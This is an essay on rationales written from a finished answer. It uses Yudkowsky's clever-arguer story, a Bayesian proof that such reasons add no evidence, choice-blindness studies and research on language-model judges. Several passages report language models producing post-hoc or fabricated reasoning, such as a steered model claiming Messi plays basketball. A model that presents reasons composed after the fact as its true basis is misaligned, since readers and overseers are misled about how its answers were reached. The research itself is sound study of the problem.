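# Rationales written from the answer: why they add no evidence, and how to read them

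## What it means to write the reasons from the answer

A rationale is the written reasons someone gives for an answer, such as the paragraph under a doctor's diagnosis, a court's written opinion, or the few sentences a chatbot prints beside its verdict. Sometimes it records how the answerer reached the answer, as readers usually assume. But a writer can also start from the finished answer and compose reasons to fit it, and the text looks much the same either way. Psychologists call this rationalization or confabulation, and researchers who study language models (the systems behind chatbots, which generate text piece by piece) mostly call it post-hoc reasoning. If the writer had nothing to go on except the answer, the reasons add no evidence, yet people often count the answer and the reasons as two separate pieces of support.

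Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, illustrated this with a story in 2007. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one holds a diamond. The boxes bear imperfect signs of what is inside. For example, boxes with diamonds have a blue stamp more often than empty ones do, and a shiny surface may point to an empty box. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with signs that favor B, leaving out every sign that favors A. Someone who is merely curious lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes at the bottom that B holds the diamond with a probability of 85%.

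The two sheets end in nearly the same sentence. If the signs on the boxes had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number, but the arguer's last line would have been the same, because the bids determined it. That line is evidence about who paid more. It may also be indirect evidence about the diamond, since an owner with a promising box might bid higher (or an owner with a poor one might, out of worry). Nothing the arguer writes above the line afterwards can strengthen that evidence.

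The arguer in the story does look at the boxes, and the stamp on B really is there, so a bidder who has never seen the boxes learns something from hearing about it, even from a hired arguer. How much selected true facts are worth as evidence is a separate question for later. A simpler case is a copywriter in another town who has never seen either box, hears the words "box B" over the telephone, and writes a paragraph in its favor.

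### Terms and measures

Four words need fixed meanings.

| Term | Meaning | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (T) | The fact in question | Which box holds the diamond |
| Evidence (E) | Whatever the answerer observed that depends on the truth | The stamp, the shine, the weight |
| Answer (A) | The conclusion that reaches the reader | "Box B" |
| Rationale (R) | The text of reasons offered for the answer | The lines above the conclusion |

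A rationale is *answer-conditioned* if its writer used the answer to write it. In the pure case, such as the copywriter's, the writer used nothing else that depends on the truth. An *evidence-based rationale* is one whose content depends on the evidence as well as on the answer, as the inquirer's list does.

Writing probabilities as odds makes it easier to measure how much evidence a piece of text provides. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Each new observation multiplies the odds. Suppose a bidder inspects only box B, and a box with a diamond has a blue stamp 60% of the time, while an empty box has one 20% of the time. The stamp is three times as probable if the box holds a diamond as if it is empty. That 3 is the *likelihood ratio*, and it turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1. An observation that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio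 of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it sounds impressive.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain somebody is, in bits. An even choice between two boxes is one bit of uncertainty, and certainty is zero. After finding the stamp, the bidder gives box B a 75% chance of holding the diamond and still has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the stamp removed less than a fifth of it. If the bidder had found no stamp, the chance of a diamond in B would have dropped to a third, leaving about 0.92 bits. The average over both outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.88 bits. The average reduction, here about 0.12 bits, is the *mutual information* between the stamp and the diamond.

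The most important quantity for rationales is *conditional mutual information*, written I(T;R|A). It measures how much, on average, the rationale reduces uncertainty about the truth for a reader who already knows the answer. Suppose the inquirer is right four times in five. A reader who sees only the answer then has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left. If the list of signs lowers that to an average of 0.60 bits, the list adds 0.12 bits of information beyond the answer. The copywriter's paragraph adds exactly zero bits, as the next section proves.

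### How the case arises

The simplest way to get reasons written from the answer is to supply the answer and ask for an explanation. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* to train a language model on its own reasoning. They had the model write out reasons for each question and kept the ones that ended in the correct answer. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasons leading there. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the result as though it had reached the answer without help.

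The same arrangement occurs when researchers ask language models to explain human decisions. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) lists an "outcome-conditioned rationale generator" among the weaker rivals to a real explanation. This system gets the decision first and writes reasons for it. Wang argues that if such a generator could pass the same evaluation as the model under study, passing it does not show that the model explains anything.

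An output format can do the same thing without anyone intending it. Developers now commonly use one language model to grade the work of another, and they have to choose whether the judge writes its verdict before or after its critique. The order matters because each new word a model generates depends on the words before it. If the verdict comes first, it becomes an input to the critique and cannot have drawn on the critique itself. One reason to put the verdict first is to save computation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored hundreds of thousands of texts and needed only the scores. Asking for the score before the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens (word fragments) to 10, and the scores agreed better with human ratings than when the explanation came first.

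Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, which compared three arrangements on medical and scientific questions: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Judges that wrote the verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. They correctly identified more of the passes than critique-first judges did, but fewer of the failures. Another model checked whether each critique supported its verdict, and the verdict-first critiques matched their verdicts better in seven of eight settings.

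That better match is weak evidence that the critiques give better reasons, because a critique written to fit a verdict should match it whether the verdict is right or wrong. The accuracy figures measure the verdicts, and a verdict-first judge can be good at those even if its explanations add very little further evidence.

Demanding the verdict early can also produce an answer that has no basis worth defending. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied judges that compare two responses. In 924 pairs the judge did not open with a verdict, and the researchers read one from its first token anyway. When they swapped the order of the responses, this forced verdict flipped on 89.7% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The forced verdicts mostly reflected which response came first, so a rationale written to support one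 would mostly be defending an effect of response order. Some developers avoid the problem by design. The output format in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) requires the judge to fill in a verdict field but puts the explanation before it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People do this too, and the best-known demonstration uses a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. On three of those trials, the experimenter had used a hidden second card to swap in the face the participant had rejected.

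Most participants said nothing about the swap. Of 354 swaps, they caught 46 on the spot, or 13%. Including participants who mentioned a swap only in the interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not help. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants caught no more than 27% of swaps on the spot.

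Participants gave reasons even for choices they had never made. Three raters who did not know which reports came from swapped trials found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or certainty between these reasons and reasons for real choices. Some of the reasons could only have come from the card in hand, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman explained the choice by the dark hair of the woman on the card. A few instead described the face the participant had actually chosen, praising a smile when only the woman in the original picture was smiling. The original choice therefore still showed up in what people said, but too rarely for a listener to rely on.

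The raters may have missed subtler differences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the procedure with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps, and analysed the transcripts much more closely, comparing 228 reports on real choices with 163 on undetected swaps. They used more than thirty measures, including counts of hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, as well as word length. They also used a statistical model of Swedish word use to compare the overall meaning of the two sets. They expected huge differences, but found only that longer reports on real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives. Neither difference remains significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither appears in the 2005 reports. The same methods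 found more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports, so they were capable of detecting differences.

This result is discouraging for a reader of rationales. The speaker's reasons sounded the same whether the card in hand showed the face the speaker had chosen or the other one, so a reader couldn't use them to tell which face the speaker chose.

Researchers now dispute whether people are really *blind* to the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) moved the task to a computer in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* and measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs and each saw eight swaps. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly picked out 84% afterwards from a sheet showing all the pairs. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures even on trials where they said nothing.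 Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly notice and keep quiet, many because they think they pressed the wrong key or that the switch is part of the experiment. Johansson has rejected a version of this explanation. He told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews after the original study showed participants were not simply afraid to speak up.

The two setups differ enough that both sides may be partly right. Eight swaps on a screen, with five seconds to look at each picture, give people more chances to become suspicious than three sleights of hand do, and only 10 of the 41 participants in the newer study spoke up at the first swap. But the newer study still supports the point that matters here, because ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap, and eight of those ten said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Someone who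 knows that the choice is not theirs and explains it anyway is literally writing reasons from an answer.

### Inputs matter, and word order does not settle them

Where the conclusion appears on the page is a poor guide to whether the reasons were written from the answer, though the story of the two boxes may suggest otherwise. The definitions above depend on what the writer had to work with, and a writer who already had the answer may still put the reasons first.

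Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small language models, which had to reason in writing before answering four kinds of yes-or-no question. Just before the reasoning began, the researchers recorded the models' internal activity and used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.99 or better for nearly every model on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behavior. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. This makes sense, because written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on that task.

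They then steered the model's internal activity toward the opposite answer while it was writing. The final answer often flipped, and the stated reasons changed with it. One model, steered toward calling a sentence about sports plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model listed true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a similar result with models that decide whether to use an outside tool, such as a search engine or calculator. Asked to play a children's song with only a volume control available, the unsteered model said it could not, while the steered model produced reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100.

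An answer that is "already in place" can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading versions, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. An early answer can also be an informed one, because the model has already processed the question by the time the probe takes its reading. One of the five models got 87.4% of the anachronism questions right without written reasoning and 87.8% with it. The answer rested on evidence, but it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

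Some written reasoning does help produce the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two models after each step of a school mathematics problem and asked for the answer immediately. Early on, the models did not have it. They worked it out over the steps, as a pupil does in long division, and a model that has not yet computed an answer cannot be writing reasons from it.

Reasons that come after an answer can also draw on evidence. A lab report gives the diagnosis in its first line and the measurements underneath, though the pathologist based the diagnosis on those measurements. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers told a model to secretly pick one of ten options. The model had not yet picked one, since every run had the same preceding text and so the same internal state, yet the later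 answers varied across the ten. Once the model had named an option, its explanations fit whichever one it had named. When the researchers instead put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the model's later explanation recovered that reason. The explanation came after the choice in both cases, but only in the second was there an earlier reason for it to draw on.

A verdict on the first line is not always final. On up to 5.5% of pairs, the judges that Villuri and colleagues studied opened with one letter and then argued their way to the other. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a judge to use a mixed format, with thinking in a separate block, then a verdict, then a reason. A user who saw only the verdict and the reason would call this format verdict-first, but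 the reason can still draw on everything in the thinking block.

### Truth, basis and checking

A person reading a rationale may want to know whether the answer is true, what the answerer based it on, or how to check it. People switch between these questions without noticing, and a rationale that is useless for one can still help with another.

An answer can be true even when its basis is poor. Zhao and colleagues describe four runs of a search system that all return the same correct answer, the year 1945. One run cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all go back to a single source, a third finds conflicting evidence and ignores it, and the last cites the conflicting evidence as support. Anyone who grades only the answer gives all four runs full marks. The problem is common. Among 256 logged answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness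 check, one third cited several web addresses that traced back to one origin. Choice blindness and the argument in Wang also concern basis in this sense. In Wang, the issue is why a person decided something, and nobody doubts what the decision was.

When readers can check a reason themselves, it doesn't matter whether the writer found it before or after settling on the answer, or who paid for the work. For example, if someone says that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 times 97, the reader can do the multiplication.

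The following sections argue only that a rationale written from the answer adds no evidence that the answer is true. The rationale may still be honest and correct. Suppose the voice on the telephone correctly tells the copywriter that the diamond is in box B, and the copywriter writes only true sentences: diamonds are small, a box of this size could easily hold one, owners often keep valuables in plain containers. If the voice had said "box A", the copywriter would have written the same true sentences about box A, so a bidder who already knew what the voice had said would learn nothing from either paragraph about where the diamond is.

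## Why such a rationale cannot change a careful reader's estimate

Suppose the person on the phone with the copywriter is an appraiser who has inspected both boxes. Half the time the light is good, and the appraiser picks the right box on 90% of those days. The rest of the time the light is poor, and the appraiser is right on 60% of days. The appraiser names a box but never mentions the light. Over many auctions, the named box holds the diamond 75% of the time, so a bidder who started at even odds and knows only that the appraiser said "box B" should put the chance that the diamond is in box B at 75%.

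The truth produces the evidence, the evidence produces the answer, and the copywriter turns the answer into a rationale:

T → E → A → R, where R = g(A, U)

The evidence E consists of the box that the signs favor and the quality of the light. The function g is the copywriter's way of turning an answer into prose. U is everything else that affects the wording, such as taste, habit, or a coin flip between two opening lines. The only condition on U is that it must be unrelated to the truth once the answer is known. Bara (2026) sets the same condition in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a paper on groups of AI agents that report on the same evidence.

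The words "for anyone who knows the answer" are necessary because the light is evidence about the diamond only when combined with the answer. Good light is equally common whichever box holds the diamond, so knowing only that the light was good doesn't help locate the diamond. But someone who also knows that the appraiser said "box B" can raise the estimate for box B from 75% to 90%. The model therefore no longer applies if the copywriter hears about the light and lets it affect the paragraph.

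### The derivation

Take a bidder who has heard the answer and now reads a particular paragraph, r.

1. P(T | A, R=r) = P(T | A) × P(R=r | T, A) / P(R=r | A). This is Bayes' rule for a reader who already knows the answer. The new estimate is the old one times a fraction, which compares how probable the paragraph is under one particular truth with how probable it is overall.
2. P(R=r | T, A) = P(g(A,U)=r | T, A). This only substitutes the definition of R.
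3. P(g(A,U)=r | T, A) = P(g(A,U)=r | A). Once the answer is fixed, only U can vary, and U is unrelated to the truth for anyone who knows the answer. The truth therefore drops out.
4. P(g(A,U)=r | A) = P(R=r | A). This substitutes the definition of R back in.

The top and bottom of the fraction in the first line are now equal, so the fraction is 1 and P(T | A, R) = P(T | A). In terms of odds, the paragraph has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the bidder's estimate stays at 75% after reading it.

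The conditional mutual information I(T;R|A) is the average of log₂[P(T | A, R) / P(T | A)] over every combination of truth, answer and rationale, weighted by how often each occurs. The ratio is always 1, so its logarithm is always 0 and the average is zero bits.

An average of zero bits means that no paragraph the copywriter might write would move the reader's estimate, because helpful paragraphs cannot cancel out misleading ones in this average. For any one answer and paragraph, averaging the logarithm over the possible truths gives the *divergence* between the reader's new probabilities and the old ones. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves the standard result that a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

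The bidder may also have private knowledge, for example from having lifted box B before the sale. The same four lines hold with that knowledge added to every condition, provided that U is unrelated to the truth for someone who has both the answer and the private knowledge. The bidder's estimate may then differ from 75%, but reading the paragraph still does not change it.

### What the appraiser's own notes would add

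Now suppose the bidder can read the appraiser's notes on the inspection and so learn whether the light was good. The table covers 200 auctions. To keep the count simple, the copywriter has only two paragraphs for each box, one lyrical and one sober, and flips a coin to choose between them.

| What the bidder has read | Auctions | Named box holds the diamond | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 200 | 150 | 75% |
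| The answer and notes showing good light | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| The answer and notes showing poor light | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| The answer and the lyrical paragraph | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| The answer and the sober paragraph | 100 | 75 | 75% |

Sorting the auctions by the notes separates the good days from the bad ones. Sorting them by the paragraphs gives two piles with the same mix of good and bad days, because the coin flip alone determined which pile each auction went into.

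A bidder who is 75% confident has 0.811 bits of uncertainty left. Reading the notes changes this to 0.469 bits on good days and 0.971 bits on bad ones, an average of 0.720. The notes therefore add about 0.091 bits to the 0.189 that the bare answer carried, which accounts for all 0.280 bits that the appraiser's evidence held about the diamond.

The notes raise the bidder's confidence to 90% as often as they lower it to 60%, so the average is the 75% the bidder started from. Other evidence need not split evenly between rises and falls, but the average must still equal the starting estimate. A reader who knows a rationale is coming cannot justifiably expect it to raise their confidence on average, because any good reason to expect that would already have raised their current estimate. Most explanations can still make a reader slightly surer, as long as a few make the reader much less sure. For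 example, nine in ten could raise the estimate from 75% to 80% if the tenth lowered it to 30%. But readers whose confidence keeps rising without such falls are making a mistake, even if some of the explanations come from people who saw the evidence.

Li, Tao and colleagues built a forecasting system around rationales that do carry evidence. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), three copies of a language model answered 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. All three saw the same half of the available documents, and each also saw a share of the rest that the others did not. They then read excerpts from one another's reasons and forecast again. The system was right on 77.9% of the questions, four to eight percentage points better than the strongest rival methods. Most of the gain disappeared if the copies all saw the same documents or stopped sharing reasons.

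A forecaster's number can give colleagues new information because it depends partly on the forecaster's private documents, so Li and colleagues go too far when they argue that forecasters who exchange only numbers can only lose information. A rationale can add only what the answer left out. If the appraiser had said "box B, 90%", the bidder would have learned everything in the notes that bears on the diamond.

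### Data processing and Blackwell

The derivation is closely related to the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the rationale R depends on the truth T only through the answer A, then I(T;R) cannot exceed I(T;A), which means the rationale contains no more information about the truth than the answer does.

The proof is short. The answer and the rationale together carry some amount of information about the truth, and one can add it up in either order:

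I(T;A) + I(T;R|A) = I(T;R) + I(T;A|R)

The second term on the left is zero, as just shown, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;A).

The inequality limits how much information the rationale carries by itself, but that amount can be more than zero. A bidder who missed the telephone call can infer from the copywriter's praise of box B what the appraiser said, and so gain the full 0.189 bits. A bidder who took the call gains nothing more from the paragraph, because it only repeats the same 0.189 bits. The mistake may be tempting partly because the paragraph is evidence for somebody who has not heard the answer.

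The same limit holds for longer chains. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies it to language models that debate by reworking one another's outputs. If each round draws only on the round before, later rounds cannot recover information about the original evidence that an earlier round lost.

A bidder may care more about money than about bits of information, but a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1951 covers decisions of every kind. Signal B is a *garbling* of signal A if somebody could produce B from A by a fixed procedure, rolling dice if necessary, without looking at the truth again. By Blackwell's theorem, A is at least as useful as B in every decision, for every starting belief, exactly when B is a garbling of A. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) state and prove this result.

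We can apply the theorem by comparing the answer alone with the answer and paragraph together. The pair is a garbling of the answer, because anyone who has the answer could hire a copywriter to write the paragraph from it. The answer is also a garbling of the pair, because anyone who has the pair can discard the paragraph. Each is therefore at least as useful as the other, so the paragraph adds no value in any decision.

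Comparing the paragraph by itself with the answer is not enough to show whether it adds evidence. If a second appraiser is also right 75% of the time, their reports have the same statistics as photocopies of the first appraiser's reports, and by the definition they count as a garbling of them. But if the second appraiser inspected the boxes separately, the two reports together are better than either one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* warns that knowing one signal is a garbling of another does not settle whether the garbled signal adds anything, because that depends on how it was produced.

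Suppose the seller asks $80 for the named box, the diamond is worth $100, and an empty box is worth nothing. A bidder with only the answer values the box at $75 and doesn't buy it. A bidder who also has the notes buys only on good days, when the box is worth $90 on average, and so gains an average of $10 on half the days, or $5 per auction. The copywriter's paragraph doesn't help a bidder tell good days from bad ones, so a careful bidder who reads it still doesn't buy.

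If the bidder could pick a box for free, even the notes would not help, because at 60% the named box is still the better choice. A rationale's failure to help with one decision is therefore poor evidence that it contains no information. The result for the copywriter's paragraph is stronger because it covers all decisions.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a similar result for explanations that accompany a computer's predictions, such as a highlighted area on a chest X-ray. If a program computes the explanation from the X-ray and the prediction, an ideal doctor who already has both gains nothing from it. The doctor has more information than the bidder, who never sees the boxes. Someone who had only the prediction could still learn from an explanation based on the X-ray, just as the bidder learns from the appraiser's notes.

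### The size of the reader's error

A less careful bidder hears "box B", reads a persuasive page in favor of box B, and feels that there are now two pieces of evidence for it. The answer turned odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1, which is 75%. If the bidder treats the page as a second, independent report that is right 75% of the time, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, which is 90%. The page should have multiplied the odds by 1, so the bidder's estimate is 15 percentage points too high.

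Every day, this bidder reaches the same estimate that the notes would have supported on a day with good light. Over 200 auctions, the bidder expects the named box to be empty 20 times, but it is empty 50 times. At a price of $80, the bidder buys every time and loses an average of $5 per auction.

A real second opinion can justify the move to 90%, because it might have disagreed. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* works through this case with the same figures. Two independent reports, each right 75% of the time, agree five times out of eight, and the reader then moves to 90%. The other three times they disagree and the reader falls back to 50%, so the average is again 75%. The copywriter agrees with the telephone report every time, so a reader who moves to 90% does so every time, with no disagreements to bring the average back to 75%.

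Bara gives p²/(p² + (1−p)²) as the estimate that two agreeing independent reports would justify for an answer that is right with probability p. A reader who mistakes a copy for an independent report wrongly reaches the same figure.

| Reliability of the answer | Estimate after counting it twice | Real chance of error | Chance of error the reader believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 40% | 31% |
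| 75% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 10% | 1.2% |

In percentage points, the overestimate is largest when the answer is right about 74% of the time, so the running example is close to the worst case. But the last two columns may matter more to someone guarding against failure, and the distortion in them keeps growing as the answer becomes more reliable. When the answer is right 90% of the time, the reader thinks an error is about eight times rarer than it is.

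The mistake also worsens a bidder's score in a forecasting game that Chodrow describes. A player states probabilities and receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over the probability given to whatever happens. A player who has no information and says 50% receives a penalty of 1 bit per round. A bidder who hears the answer and says 75% averages 0.811 bits, while one who reads the copywriter's paragraph and says 90% averages 0.944. By counting the answer twice, the second bidder loses about 70% of the benefit of hearing it.

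The reader cannot guard against this from the text alone. Bara points out that two agreeing reports may be a report and its copy or two independent findings, and that the words can be identical in both cases. The right estimate is 75% if the second report is a copy and 90% if it is independent. A rule based only on the reports and their reliability has to give the same estimate for both. The best compromise is 82.5%, which is wrong by 7.5 points either way. To do better, the reader needs to know something about how the second report was produced.

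### Length, detail and coherence

The derivation does not depend on how good the paragraph is. The copywriter's skill, diligence and general eloquence are all part of g and U, and the four lines hold for any g. Bara similarly defines a report that adds nothing as one with zero conditional mutual information, and notes that such a report may use new language and even present a new argument.

Length and detail don't make a rationale evidence, even though they make its exact text improbable. A copywriter told "box B" might produce one exact paragraph only once in a billion attempts, but that chance is the same whichever box holds the diamond, because the copywriter has heard the same words in both cases. The likelihood ratio is still 1. Giving ten reasons doesn't help either, because the reader would only be multiplying the odds by 1 ten times.

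Coherence is a little different, because a muddled explanation can be a sign of a bad answer when the person who found the answer also explains it. An appraiser who saw very little may struggle to give clear reasons. But the copywriter can write just as easily for the wrong box as for the right one, so a smooth paragraph is evidence of the copywriter's skill and not of whether the box is right.

A high score for explanation quality doesn't mean a rationale should change a reader's estimate. *REV* (2022) scores written rationales by how much new information, such as background knowledge, they add in support of the answer. The baseline is a "vacuous rationale", which merely combines the question and the answer in a statement. The score can distinguish a rich explanation from an empty one, but it measures support for whichever answer the rationale defends, whether or not that answer is true.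 A paragraph of relevant facts about jewelry boxes could outscore a bare restatement and still leave the bidder at 75%.

### The assumptions

The proof assumes that the writer's only access to the truth is through the same answer the reader gets. This assumption fails if the copywriter looks into the boxes or hears something the bidder does not. If the appraiser tells the copywriter "box B, and I had a very good view" but the bidder learns only "box B", the copywriter's paragraph may reveal that the appraiser had a very good view.

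The condition is harder to meet when the writer is a language model, because the model has learned a great deal about the world in training. Bara notes that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using that knowledge, so withholding documents from the model is not enough. Bara therefore used invented companies in the experiments and, as a check, asked the model to estimate each company's revenue from its name alone. The model's errors were about five times as large as those from giving the same typical figure every time. The correlation between its estimates and the true revenues was 0.165, below the limit of 0.20 that Bara had set in advance.

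The second assumption is that nobody uses the truth to select which rationales the reader sees. An editor who prints only well-written paragraphs does not violate this assumption, because the choice depends only on the text. But if the editor looks inside the boxes and tends to reject paragraphs about empty ones, a paragraph's publication is evidence that its box is not empty, even though the copywriter knew nothing about the contents. The training method of Zelikman and colleagues also uses the truth to select rationales when it keeps only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

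The third assumption is that the reader can draw every consequence of what they already know, which real readers can't do. Suppose the auction catalog in the bidder's bag lists the weight of each box, and the copywriter, who has never seen the catalog, writes that a box containing a diamond should weigh slightly more. The bidder takes out the catalog and checks. An ideal reader would already have compared the weights, but this bidder has learned something from the copywriter's paragraph, even though it contained no evidence about these boxes.

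Standard information theory cannot account for such a gain, because it measures information for readers with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure for readers with limited computing power and shows that computation can increase it, contrary to the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and its own practice, so by the standard measure it learned almost nothing. Guo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a real doctor, unlike their ideal one, may find it easier to use an explanation than to extract the same information from the X-ray.

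## When a rationale written from the answer still tells the reader something

The copywriter in the proof knew nothing about the sale except the words "box B". Few real writers know that little. Language models have knowledge from training, hired arguers can inspect the boxes, and some readers can test what a writer tells them. In these cases the reader can learn about the truth from something other than the answer, so the rationale may be useful, though often less than it seems.

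### What the writer already knows

Suppose a language model takes over the copywriter's job and is told to praise box B. Its training data included reports of the same seller's earlier auctions, where the diamond was usually in box B, and it mentions this in its paragraph. A bidder who had never heard of those auctions now has a good reason to go above 75%.

Bara allows for this by adding the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, to the formula for the rationale. If W is the information the parameters store about the question, the rationale becomes R = g(A, W, U). The truth no longer drops out in the third line of the derivation, because W can vary with the truth even when the answer is fixed.

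If U is pure chance, the rationale still cannot add more than the model's knowledge would add if the reader could see all of it, so I(T;R|A) is at most I(T;W|A). To guarantee that the rationale adds nothing, W and U together must be unrelated to the truth for a reader who knows the answer. Bara also allows for a convention under which the model's memory does not count as evidence. That may suit someone auditing where a conclusion came from, but a bidder who wants the diamond should use the memory if it is informative.

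How much the rationale can add depends on who chose the answer. If the model picked box B and then defended the pick, the answer already reflects its information about the earlier auctions, and the rationale can add only what the answer left out, such as how lopsided the earlier results were. If the appraiser picked the box, the model's information may be new to everyone. But if the earlier diamonds had mostly turned up in box A, a model told to defend box B would probably not have mentioned them.

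Models are also poor at explaining why a correct answer is correct. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this by giving each model a question and its correct answer and asking for an explanation. The questions came from two collections that require combining several facts and that include reference reasoning. The explanations frequently failed to match that reasoning, even on questions the model could answer without help. They commonly left out key facts, followed a flawed line of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on one collection, but less, and less consistently, on the other.

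All the answers in that experiment were correct, so it cannot show whether a reader could tell explanations of true answers from explanations of false ones. It does suggest that models often fail to convey their knowledge of an answer when they explain it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a training shortcut like the one in Zelikman and colleagues. They found that training on reasoning written from the correct answer made the resulting models worse, even though every answer in the training data was right.

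### True answers are easier to defend

Some false claims are hard to argue for. A lawyer can more easily defend a client who was abroad than one who was filmed at the scene. If a convincing case is easier to write for a true answer than for a false one, a convincing case is evidence that the answer is true, even when the writer started from it and wanted only to persuade.

In the earlier example, the box the appraiser names holds the diamond 75% of the time. Suppose a clever arguer now hears which box was named and looks for facts in its favor, but may write only what is true. The arguer can produce a convincing case for 95% of the named boxes that hold a diamond and for 80% of the empty ones. Over 400 auctions, the results would be as follows.

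| Result | Named box holds the diamond | Named box is empty | Share with the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguer makes a convincing case | 285 | 80 | 78% |
| The arguer fails | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| All auctions | 300 | 100 | 75% |

A convincing case has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19, and raises the estimate by three percentage points. A failure to make one has a likelihood ratio of 5/20 and lowers the estimate by 32 points. The arguer succeeds in more than nine auctions out of ten, so the average estimate stays at 75%. On average, the outcome provides about 0.033 bits of information, roughly a third of what the appraiser's notes would have added.

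Nearly all the practical value comes from the cases where the arguer fails. If a chance at the $100 diamond is priced at $70, a bidder with only the answer buys every time and gains $5 on average. A bidder who doesn't buy when the arguer fails gains about $7.40 on average. Reading the successful cases carefully adds nothing to that difference, because the bidder would have bought anyway.

The original copywriter writes as easily for an empty box as for a full one, so that copywriter could never produce the gap between 95% and 80%. The gap must come either from a writer who looked for facts and found fewer, or from a reader who noticed something wrong.

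The effect also shrinks as arguers improve. If a more skilled arguer can make a convincing case for 99% of full boxes and 97% of empty ones, success raises the bidder's estimate only to 75.4%. Hiring several arguers has a similar effect. Suppose the owner hires three of the original arguers, who succeed or fail independently, and shows the bidder only the best page. At least one succeeds for 99.99% of full boxes and 99.2% of empty ones, so a convincing page raises the estimate to just 75.1%. A language model can write a dozen versions in a minute, so a reader who sees one polished defense should consider how many drafts came before it.

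### What the arguer chose to say

So far this report has treated the arguer's case as a whole, either convincing or not. A real case contains particular facts, and the bidder may want to know what to do with each one. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a rule for facts that come from someone with a side to defend. The reader should update on the fact together with the speaker's decision to mention it, which requires some idea of how the speaker decides what to mention.

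The example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* is a biased coin. It comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both kinds of coin are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right estimate that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, because it depends on why the speaker mentioned those flips:

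- If the speaker chose the three positions before flipping, each head doubles the odds, and the estimate rises to 89%.
- If the speaker names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three to name, the report is nearly as likely from either coin. A coin that favors heads gives at least three in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and the other coin does so 70% of the time. The estimate is 59%.
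- If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the estimate falls to 6%.

The same true sentence supports all three estimates. A listener who hears only "three heads" and multiplies the odds by eight has assumed, without noticing, that the first speaker said it.

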